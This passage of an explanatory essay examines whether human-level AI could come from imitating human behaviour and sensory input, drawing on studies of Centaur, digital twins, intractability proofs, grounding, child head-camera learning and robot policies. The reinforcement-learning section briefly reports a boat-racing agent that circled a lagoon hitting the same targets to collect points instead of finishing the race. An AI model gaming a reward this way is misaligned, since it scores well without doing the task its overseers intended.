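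How quickly errors compound also depends on the kind of action. Compounding tends to be milder when the program chooses from a fixed list, such as the tokens of a language, and a 2024 result by Dylan Foster and colleagues suggests that a suitable loss can remove the extra dependence on the length of the task. Movement is harder because a steering angle or grip force can be slightly wrong in infinitely many ways. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives cases in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even with longer demonstrations. An error of one millimetre that grew by 10% at each step would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

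### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. This is the modern form of the rewards and punishments Turing wanted for his child machine. Because the program practises in situations its own mistakes have produced, it can learn to recover from them. It can also do better than the people it first learned from, because the score measures success rather than resemblance to a person.

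In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported on AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. For comparison, they trained a similar network to imitate expert players. This network predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train.

A program can learn Go from nothing because the game has simple rules and a definite winner. In most other fields, such a program would almost never do anything worth rewarding, so developers first train it to imitate human behaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a language model that had learned from text and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. This second stage included no worked solutions, but the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

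Reinforcement learning also creates new training data, which may become important as the supply of human text runs short. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that language models would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if existing trends continued.

However, somebody has to supply the score, and legal advice or a novel is much harder to check than a number. Companies often ask people to compare answers and then train a second model to predict their preferences, which makes human judgement the standard again. A program may also find a way to score well without doing the job. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

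### Centaur

Developers train most language models to imitate people in order to make the models useful. A few projects have instead tried to encode human behaviour for its own sake, including people's errors and biases. The largest is Centaur, which *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents as able to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

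The researchers first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychological experiments on learning, memory and decision-making, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what the person chose. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. They calculated the loss only on the human choices, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

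Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on data from the rest. They compared it with the unmodified Llama and with 14 models that psychologists and statisticians had designed for particular kinds of task. The figures below are average losses, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
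| Familiar experiment, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar gambling task, third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 means that it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat those models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The test with a new story replaced the spaceships Centaur had seen in training with magic carpets.

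The gap on the gambling task is less impressive than it looks. The specialised model had to use settings from a two-option version of the task, and its loss of 0.98 is hardly better than the 1.10 expected from guessing at random among three options. Psych-101 also included tasks with more than three options, although none with exactly three. On logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama, but its loss of 1.65 means it gave people's answers a typical probability of only 19%.

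Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play whole sessions by itself, with each choice depending on its own earlier ones. This is a harder test because errors can compound. In one gambling task it scored 54.1 points on average, close to the human participants' 52.8. In another task, some of its runs relied on planning, some on habit and some on a mixture, and people vary in the same way. Centaur had therefore learned something about the variety of human behaviour as well as the average.

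Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested what Centaur had learned by removing the task instructions, or replacing them with an order to give one particular answer every time. Either change would make a person behave differently. Centaur did best with the original instructions, but without them it often still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. It had apparently learned to rely on other patterns in the text, such as the run of earlier choices. This is a serious weakness in a model that is supposed to work for any experiment, because the instructions distinguish a new experiment from earlier ones.

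Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. This fits Zanichelli and colleagues' prediction that a simulation is likely to fail outside its training data. An ACT-R model would not make this mistake, because its design includes the limits of human memory.

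*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Centaur includes no proposed mechanism of thought, and the same method would probably work on any data with statistical regularities, human or not. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted human players in economic games much better than artificial ones, with 64% accuracy against 35%. The finished model has therefore learned something specifically human, but this does not answer the objection, since the same training on records of artificial players might have produced a good model of them.

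### Copies of individual people

Psych-101 contains hardly any information about who the participants were, so Centaur can adapt to a person only through the choices they have already made in the session. Other researchers have tried to model particular people.

In a 2024 study now called *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. They compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances.

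When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their answers. The models matched about 69%, or 85% of the participants' own rate. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and political views reached 71% on the same scale, so the interviews improved the score by 14 points. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites the 85% figure as background to a study in which simulated adults judge Canada's national AI strategy.

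A second group of studies builds "digital twins" from questionnaires. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a dataset in which over 2,000 people each answered more than 500 questions. Across 17 tasks, the twins' accuracy was 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. The researchers tried over a dozen ways of presenting the data to the language models, and all did about equally well.

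These scores don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from knowing the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares several versions of each twin on questions from new studies, using a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Twins with a person's full set of answers scored 0.748, and twins with only demographic information scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers about each person therefore added almost nothing. The correlation between twins and the people they copy, which measures whether a twin gives higher answers when the person does, averaged only about 0.2.

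A low average error can hide this failure. If everyone scores between 3 and 4 for sociability on a five-point scale, a program that predicts 3.5 for everyone is never wrong by more than half a point, but it can't tell a sociable person from a shy one. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), language models predicted people's personality scores from their writing, and most predicted similar scores for everyone. GPT-4 was a partial exception on some traits.

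The interview study and the later twin studies are compatible because a two-hour conversation about a person's life covers much of what the General Social Survey asks, whereas the later studies tested the twins on things the people they modelled had never discussed. Existing methods can retrieve or slightly extend what a person has said, but there is little evidence that they can predict how that person would respond to something new.

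### Whether behaviour reveals the mechanism

A complete record of a person's behaviour would contain much more than two hours of conversation, but it still might not show what kind of mind produced it. The philosopher Ned Block argued this in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), using the example of an imagined machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table.

In Block's thought experiment, programmers list everything a questioner might type first and write a sensible reply to each. They do the same for everything the questioner might type next, and so on until they have a table covering every possible conversation of, say, an hour. The machine only has to look up the conversation so far and print the next line. It would pass Turing's imitation game every time, but Block held that it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded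 that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Nobody could build this machine. If the questioner had only 1,000 choices at each of 50 turns, the table would need 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. But size is important when judging real machines. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that anything small enough to fit in the universe must get its answers by a more general method than a table, so passing a long enough test is good evidence of intelligence. A language model with a trillion parameters is far too small to contain Block's table, although it may have memorised the answers to many common questions.

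Ruling out the table still leaves many possible mechanisms. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sorting a list. One method compares neighbouring items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Another takes one item at a time and inserts it in its proper place. Both produce the same sorted list, and brains, computers or water pipes could carry out either. Someone who sees only the finished list can't tell which method produced it.

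Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. With help from Centaur and another language model, they found a one-line formula that combines the number of good ratings with the reliability of the experts who gave them. The formula explained the choices about as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the formula scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5.

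Other observations, such as timing, can narrow down the possible mechanisms. When a list doubles in length, sorting it by swapping neighbours takes about four times as long, while faster methods take little more than twice as long, so timing can show which kind of method was used. Psychologists use reaction times and errors in the same way, as in the memory experiments behind ACT-R. But finding the right mechanism may be hard even with complete, error-free observations. According to a summary in *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), Patricia Rich and colleagues argued in "How Hard Is Cognitive Science?" (2021) that inferring mental processes from such data is computationally intractable, and in some cases impossible for any algorithm.

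### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

Someone who wants AGI may not care whether a machine works the way a person does, as long as it behaves as well as one. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that machine learning cannot feasibly produce even human-like behaviour. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a program with such behaviour therefore exists, but they claim that finding it from data would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

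A problem is tractable if the work it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n²*, and intractable if the work grows much faster, for example as *2ⁿ*. At *n* = 300, *n²* is 90,000, while *2ⁿ* is about 10⁹⁰. An input of 300 binary digits holds fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real one:

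- She can draw as many examples of situations and human responses as she likes, without errors or bias.
- She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- She knows that a program of acceptable size exists that does the job.
- Her method has to succeed only some of the time, and the program it finds has to be only slightly better than chance.

In formal terms, let *B* be the set of possible behaviours and *B_s* the behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, such that

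*Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)*

Here *n* is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. If 4 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, the chance is 0.4%. The margin *ε(n)* may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some power of *1/n*.

The proof connects this task to another, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives pairs of an input and a yes-or-no answer, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. His proof, like most of its kind, relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

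Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could apply it to the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on fresh pairs, repeat this many times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, she would conclude that the first case holds, and otherwise that the second does. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible, so her fast learning method cannot exist.

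Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its major abilities, such as language. They describe existing systems as "decoys", which seem human until somebody tests them rigorously. They also do not think engineers could avoid the problem by building one ability at a time, because combining the abilities would be intractable.

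### Replies to the intractability claim

The main published reply is by Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He accepts that the argument works if the learning method must handle any data that a computer can generate efficiently. But the conclusion is about human behaviour, which is only one kind of data and is highly structured. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and sentences mostly follow grammar. A method might learn from human data and fail on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

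Guerzhoy shows the gap by applying the proof to a different subject. The mathematics does not refer to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs" and conclude that no program can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of pictures. Programs have done this since 2012. The same reasoning would also prove that no program can learn to tell dark images from light ones, which is trivially easy.

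A problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases that matter. For example, it is hard in general to decide whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables can satisfy a list of conditions, but computers can do it quickly if each condition mentions at most two variables. Training neural networks is another example. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is hard in general to decide whether a network with just two hidden units can fit a given set of examples. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out, that does not make every practical case hard, and engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters. But it does mean that training may not find a suitable network even if one exists.

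Defenders of the proof could try to show that human behaviour is partly unlearnable. For example, people can follow a procedure for encrypting a message, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy answers that people do such things with pen and paper or a computer, following methods that are in the written record. The learning problem might become easy if the data included the intermediate steps. If somebody deliberately left them out, the problem would no longer be an interesting test of intelligence.

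He also notes that every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias that suits pictures. A bias that suits human behaviour in general may exist, and nobody has proved that it doesn't. Children learn language from a limited number of examples, which suggests that a suitable bias exists at least for language. But they start with a brain that evolution has shaped, so their success does not show that an engineer could find the right bias in a reasonable time.

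Guerzhoy's central objection is correct, so the theorem does not establish that AGI through machine learning is infeasible. He does not claim to have shown that it is feasible. No single experiment can settle the question, because the theorem describes how the work required grows as situations become more complex. Centaur's better-than-chance results on short laboratory tasks are consistent with either view.

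### Reproducing a person and obtaining general ability

A copy of one person should forget what that person forgets and make the same mistakes, so a machine that can repeat 256 digits has failed. The evidence also has to come from that person, which is why a diary is not enough and why the digital twins did so poorly on new questions. People's inconsistency limits how well anyone can test the copy. They repeat only 81% of their answers after two weeks, so when a model disagrees with one of them, the model may be wrong or the person may have changed their mind.

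A program can have general ability without matching any particular person, so one that learns by imitation can draw on the writing of millions of people. If a task can be scored reliably, reinforcement learning can then improve the program beyond its examples. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero beat the network that imitated expert players, although it predicted those players' moves less accurately than the network did. Even a corrected version of the intractability theorem might not apply to such a program, because the theorem is about matching human behaviour rather than solving the problems that people solve.

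The obstacles on this path are long tasks in which errors compound, work that nobody can score reliably, and gaps in the records. Some gaps are in reasoning. A published proof, for example, usually omits failed attempts. Other gaps are in touch and force. A surgeon's notes describe an operation but contain almost nothing about how the tissue felt or how hard the surgeon pressed.

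## Giving a machine human sensory input

Cameras, microphones and touch sensors could supply some of what written records leave out, such as how tissue feels to a surgeon. The encoding proposal assumes that a machine connected to these sensors would receive the same input as a person. Researchers disagree about how much of this input, if any, a general intelligence needs.

### How a sensor reading becomes a representation

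A digital camera divides its view into pixels and records three numbers for each one, the brightness of red, green and blue light. SAYCam is a collection of about 500 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. According to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), each frame has 640 × 480 pixels. One frame therefore contains 921,600 numbers, and at 30 frames a second the camera produces almost 28 million numbers a second.

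If the child's head turns slightly, most of these numbers change, although the room stays the same. A neural network therefore converts each frame into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers that should be similar for similar scenes. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used a network that cuts a frame of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 squares. It turns each square into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers that update each list using the others. This produces one list of 768 numbers for the whole frame, which a last step reduces to 512 numbers whose meanings nobody decides in advance.

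Sound goes through similar steps. A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. Whisper, the OpenAI program that Vong and Lake used to transcribe the children's videos, converts these measurements into the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands every hundredth of a second, and a network turns the result into text. GelSight, a common touch sensor developed at MIT, has a camera behind a soft gel pad. The camera photographs the dents that objects make in the pad, so a network can process touch as images.

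### How much information a child receives

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image-recognition networks, left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds AI to learn from video. He argues that language models miss most of what there is to learn. In a 2026 talk, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. He said a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through sight.

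LeCun's figure for the child assumes 16,000 waking hours and two million optic-nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second:

*16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 1 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes*

LeCun has assumed that a language model is trained on 30 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The near-tie between child and model depends heavily on the data rate assumed for each nerve fibre. In a 2024 version of the comparison, he assumed ten bytes a second, and the child received about 50 times as much data as the largest language models.

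Measuring what people do with their senses gives a very different number. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and eight bits make a byte. A fast typist produces two words, or about ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so typing carries about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, players study the cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took 5.5 seconds to memorise which of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements the cube was in, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Other tasks range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

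16,000 hours at 10 bits a second comes to 72 megabytes. The table shows totals for the same number of hours, using rates estimated at different points between the eye and behaviour. The lower figures for the retina and the visual cortex, the part of the brain that first processes images, come from *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity.

| Where the information is counted | Bits per second | Bytes in 16,000 hours |
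|---|---|---|
| Colour receptors of both eyes (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Both optic nerves, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 200 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun) | 16 million | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 7.2 × 10¹² |
| Reaching the input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
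| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7.2 × 10⁷ |

LeCun's number is the amount of data a nerve transmits, including everything the brain later discards. Successive moments of vision are mostly alike, so the data could be compressed a great deal. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but argues that it is full of evidence about how objects move and fall.

Zheng and Meister's number measures how quickly a person's actions can determine the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. That omission matters for a robot, though Sauerbrei found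 Zheng and Meister's argument close to airtight for conscious tasks and memories.

People might also absorb far more than 10 bits a second without noticing. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The stripes rewired part of their visual cortex, but the kittens had learned only that edges lie within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information. Because the calculation covers one simple property of images, it is weak evidence about richer regularities, such as how cloth folds or milk pours, which children also learn without being able to describe them.

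Neither number measures how much information intelligence needs. A driver who brakes for a child in the road makes a decision worth about one bit, but she needs the whole picture to make it because she does not know beforehand which part will matter. The amount needed also depends on what the learner starts with. Zheng and Meister put the human genome's contribution to the brain at no more than 0.8 gigabytes, about eleven times the 72 megabytes, and a machine that starts without that information might need much more experience.

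Language models need far more words than children do. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates that a child who hears 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day hears about 42 million words between the ages of one and five. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens are about 20 trillion words, or nearly 500,000 times as many. Sight may explain part of this gap, but so may the brain's inherited structure or a child's ability to ask questions.

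### Symbols and bodies

Some philosophers and psychologists argue that a machine without senses cannot mean anything by its words. Cyc could infer that a horse has a head, but its symbol for "horse" was connected only to other symbols. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more characters that need defining.

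In Harnad's proposed solution, the system first forms copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors and uses them to judge how alike two views are. It then learns from many examples which features separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. The word "horse" becomes the name of whatever has those features. Once the system has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can learn from a description alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first one it sees.

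According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad aimed his argument only at programs that manipulate symbols by rule, and he was hopeful of a solution because he thought neural networks could learn the features. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats text itself as ungrounded, which would extend the problem to any model that has learned only from text. In robotics, Luc Steels argued that the problem had to some extent been solved, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025).

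The embodiment thesis goes further and holds that intelligence depends on having a body that can act as well as sense. An infant who pushes a cup off a table learns about cups more directly than one who only watches. In "Building Brains for Bodies" (1993), Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein of MIT proposed Cog, a humanoid robot that would learn to think by building on its bodily experience and gradually moving to more abstract tasks.

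Cog had a torso, a head, two arms and several cameras. *The Cog Project* (Brooks et al., 1999) reports that it could follow a moving object with its eyes, find faces, nod back at someone who nodded, and turn a crank. It also learned by trial and error to point at things it saw, looking at where its hand had gone and correcting the movement. When work on Cog ended in 2003, its abilities were still far below a small child's. This is evidence that a human-like body is not enough to produce human-like learning. But Cog is a poor test of whether a body is necessary, because engineers had designed many of its behaviours by hand and the learning methods of the 1990s were weak.

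### People born without a sense, and models without any

People who are born blind receive almost none of the 10¹⁴ bytes in LeCun's calculation, yet they become lawyers, programmers and mathematicians. They also know a good deal about how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny of Johns Hopkins University asked blind and sighted people to sort and compare animals by appearance. The two groups largely agreed about size and shape, but much less about colour. Blind people could have inferred an animal's shape from its relatives or its way of life, but colour is harder to infer this way.

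People can also understand movements they cannot make themselves. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) found that people born without fully formed arms could recognise and interpret other people's hand actions as well as anyone else. This counts against the theory that people must simulate an action with their own motor system to understand it.

These cases show that no single sense is indispensable, but a mind may still need at least one. Blind people can still touch and hear, and they have bodies. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers says he knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never learn to think.

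Chalmers argues that a machine might think without senses because nothing in the idea of thinking rules it out. He imagines a being with no senses that proves theorems about prime numbers. The being would only partly grasp concepts that depend on perception, such as "red", but the evidence that "two" or "therefore" depends on perception is weak. Chalmers also argues that language connects a model to the world indirectly. People wrote about Barack Obama in response to what he did, so a model that learns from their sentences may be able to refer to him too. These arguments are a good reply to the claim that thought without senses is impossible, but they leave open whether any existing model thinks.

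Experiments on text-trained models show where the lack of senses matters. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from models of the GPT-4 generation. The models' ratings were close to people's for how pleasant or emotionally intense a word is, less close for how strongly people associate it with a sense such as smell, and least close for which part of the body it involves. Models also trained on images came closer to human ratings on visual questions. However, Chalmers notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well as the version with images on exams such as those for law school. Text therefore seems to be enough for much professional knowledge, and weakest for the movement and sensation that Polanyi said people cannot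 put into words.

### Learning words through a child's camera

Harnad's proposal requires a machine to learn from raw experience which things a word names. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on recordings of one SAYCam child aged 6 to 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, gave 600,000 frames paired with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

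The model has one network for frames and another for utterances, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Training moves the embeddings of a frame and an utterance from the same moment closer together, and pushes mismatched pairs apart. For a batch of *N* pairs, one half of the loss is

*L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln [exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ)]*

Here *vᵢ* is the embedding of frame *i*, *uⱼ* is the embedding of utterance *j*, and the product *v · u* is large when the two are similar. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the best match stands out. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right utterance for that frame, and the other half of the loss uses the probability of the right frame for a given utterance. If the word "ball" often occurs when a ball is in view, its embedding ends up near those of pictures of balls.

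Vong and colleagues then gave the model a word and four pictures and tested whether it chose the right one. Guessing gives 25%.

| Model | 22 concepts, frames from the child's camera | 64 concepts, objects on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same recordings, frames and utterances mismatched | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

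The result for mismatched recordings shows that the model learned from words and sights occurring together. It nearly matched CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, which is impressive for 61 hours of video, but it fell behind when objects appeared on an unfamiliar background. It also did poorly on "hand" and "toy", whose appearance varies a lot. The model was trained on transcripts, so it never had to pick words out of a stream of sound, which is a large part of an infant's task. It also didn't have to learn grammar or produce speech.

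Vong and Lake later repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children, using automatic transcripts. Separate models for each child learned to connect words with objects, and the results depended more on the child's recordings than on the choice of network. Jeffrey Bowers, one of Centaur's critics, objected in 2025 that such models are not trained the way children learn. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses this objection with a model that still learns words when it sees the recordings once, in their original order. The model in *Objects Before Words* (2026) picks out objects and follows them from frame to frame before matching them with words. This raised accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points on a 15-concept version of the camera test.

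These experiments weaken the claim that machines need internet-scale data to connect any word with the world. They do not show whether such a model would reach a four-year-old's understanding if trained on all 16,000 hours, because nobody has recorded that much of one childhood. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trains on 478 hours from the three children combined, about 3% of one child's 16,000 hours.

### Video world models

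A child also learns to predict what will happen next. LeCun calls a system that does this a world model. In remarks published by Brown University (2026), he defined it as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A machine could use a world model to plan, by imagining several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result.

LeCun argues that a world model should not predict every pixel. When a camera turns in an unfamiliar room, what comes into view cannot be predicted exactly, and a model trained to minimise its average error produces a blur. His alternative, JEPA, predicts an embedding of the next scene, which can leave out unpredictable detail. A model that generates pixels can also avoid the blur by producing one plausible future instead of averaging them all. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates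 sharp scenes that a user can walk through for a few minutes.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested LeCun's approach on robots. They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having it predict the embeddings of what was hidden. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network, which predicts how the embedding changes when a robot arm moves. To carry out a task, the program receives a photograph of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and makes the one whose predicted result is most like the photograph. It then takes a new camera image and repeats the process, which takes about 16 seconds per movement.

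The researchers used robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The program picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot policy trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials. But people had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages, and the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked.

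LeCun says AMI's video models can tell when something impossible happens on screen. Earlier models of this type learned enough about gravity and solid objects from video to do so, but only in a narrow range of scenes. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues report that one version told possible from impossible events in 98% of pairs from a test with simple animated objects. *IntPhys 2*, published a few months later by Florian Bordes and colleagues, used more complex scenes. Most models did no better than guessing on these, while people were almost always right.

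### Robots that learn from human demonstrations

Most robots that handle household objects learn by imitating people, who either steer the robot through the task or wear a camera while doing it themselves. The resulting program is called a policy.

Variety in the demonstrations matters more than their number. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Fanqi Lin and colleagues, 2024), people demonstrated tasks using a hand-held gripper with a camera. Training a policy on more places and objects steadily improved its performance with new ones, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies for two tasks that succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. At that rate, a robot would complete ten such tasks in a row only about 35% of the time.

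Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tested robots on longer tasks in 2025. It trained a policy called π0.5 on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots working in homes and a much larger set of web images and data from other robots. Robots running π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, although they still made mistakes. When trained on data from about 100 homes, the policy performed nearly as well in new homes as one trained on data from the test homes.

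First-person video could provide much more material, since people can record it while they work. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Simar Kareer and colleagues added such video to a robot policy's training data, which roughly doubled the robot's performance in situations shown only in the human video. The benefit appeared only after the policy had trained on data from many different robots and places, so the video did not replace robot experience.

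### Touch, smell and the state of the body

Video shows that a hand has closed around an egg, but not how hard it is squeezing. In *Learning the signatures of the human grasp using a scalable tactile glove* (2019), Subramanian Sundaram and colleagues describe a glove with 548 pressure sensors, whose readings allowed a neural network to identify many of 26 objects. The skin on the gripping side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which respond to vibration and stretching as well as pressure. No collection of recorded touch is remotely comparable to the text and video on the internet.

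Smell is further behind. Brian Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, trained a network to predict how a chemical smells to people. For 53% of the new chemicals they tested, its description was closer to a human panel's average than the typical panellist's was. But the network had to be given each chemical's structure. No widely used device records the smell of a room as a camera records its appearance.

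Recordings of the body are also incomplete. BabyView, a newer collection of video from children's head cameras, also includes sensor data on head movement, and a watch can measure a pulse, but neither records hunger, nausea or the effort of lifting something.

There is little evidence that these gaps matter for work that consists of reading, calculating and writing. People born without a sense of smell can do this work, and text-trained models do much of it without a body. The gaps matter more to a cook checking whether milk has gone off, or a doctor feeling for a lump. If AGI has to cover only cognitive work, a machine could leave some of these tasks to people, but it would still need a way to get the results.

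The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has argued that bodily feelings guide even abstract decisions. In experiments by his group, healthy people began to sweat before choosing from a risky deck of cards, while patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes did not, and kept choosing badly. In a later study by Nigel North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001), people whose spinal injuries had cut off much of the feedback from their bodies did as well on the card task as uninjured people, which counts against a strong version of Damasio's theory. The injured people had all grown up with that feedback, though, so the result does not show whether someone could learn to make good decisions without ever having had it.

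## Testing machines against a list of human abilities

The encoding proposal assumes that general intelligence is a set of abilities that people can list and supply one by one. Psychologists have spent over a century drawing up such a list from mental test results. In 2025 a group of AI researchers turned it into a definition of AGI, with a score from 0 to 100%.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

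The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but are less reliably good at rotating shapes in their heads. When scores on several tests rise and fall together, psychologists infer that one underlying ability contributes to all of them.

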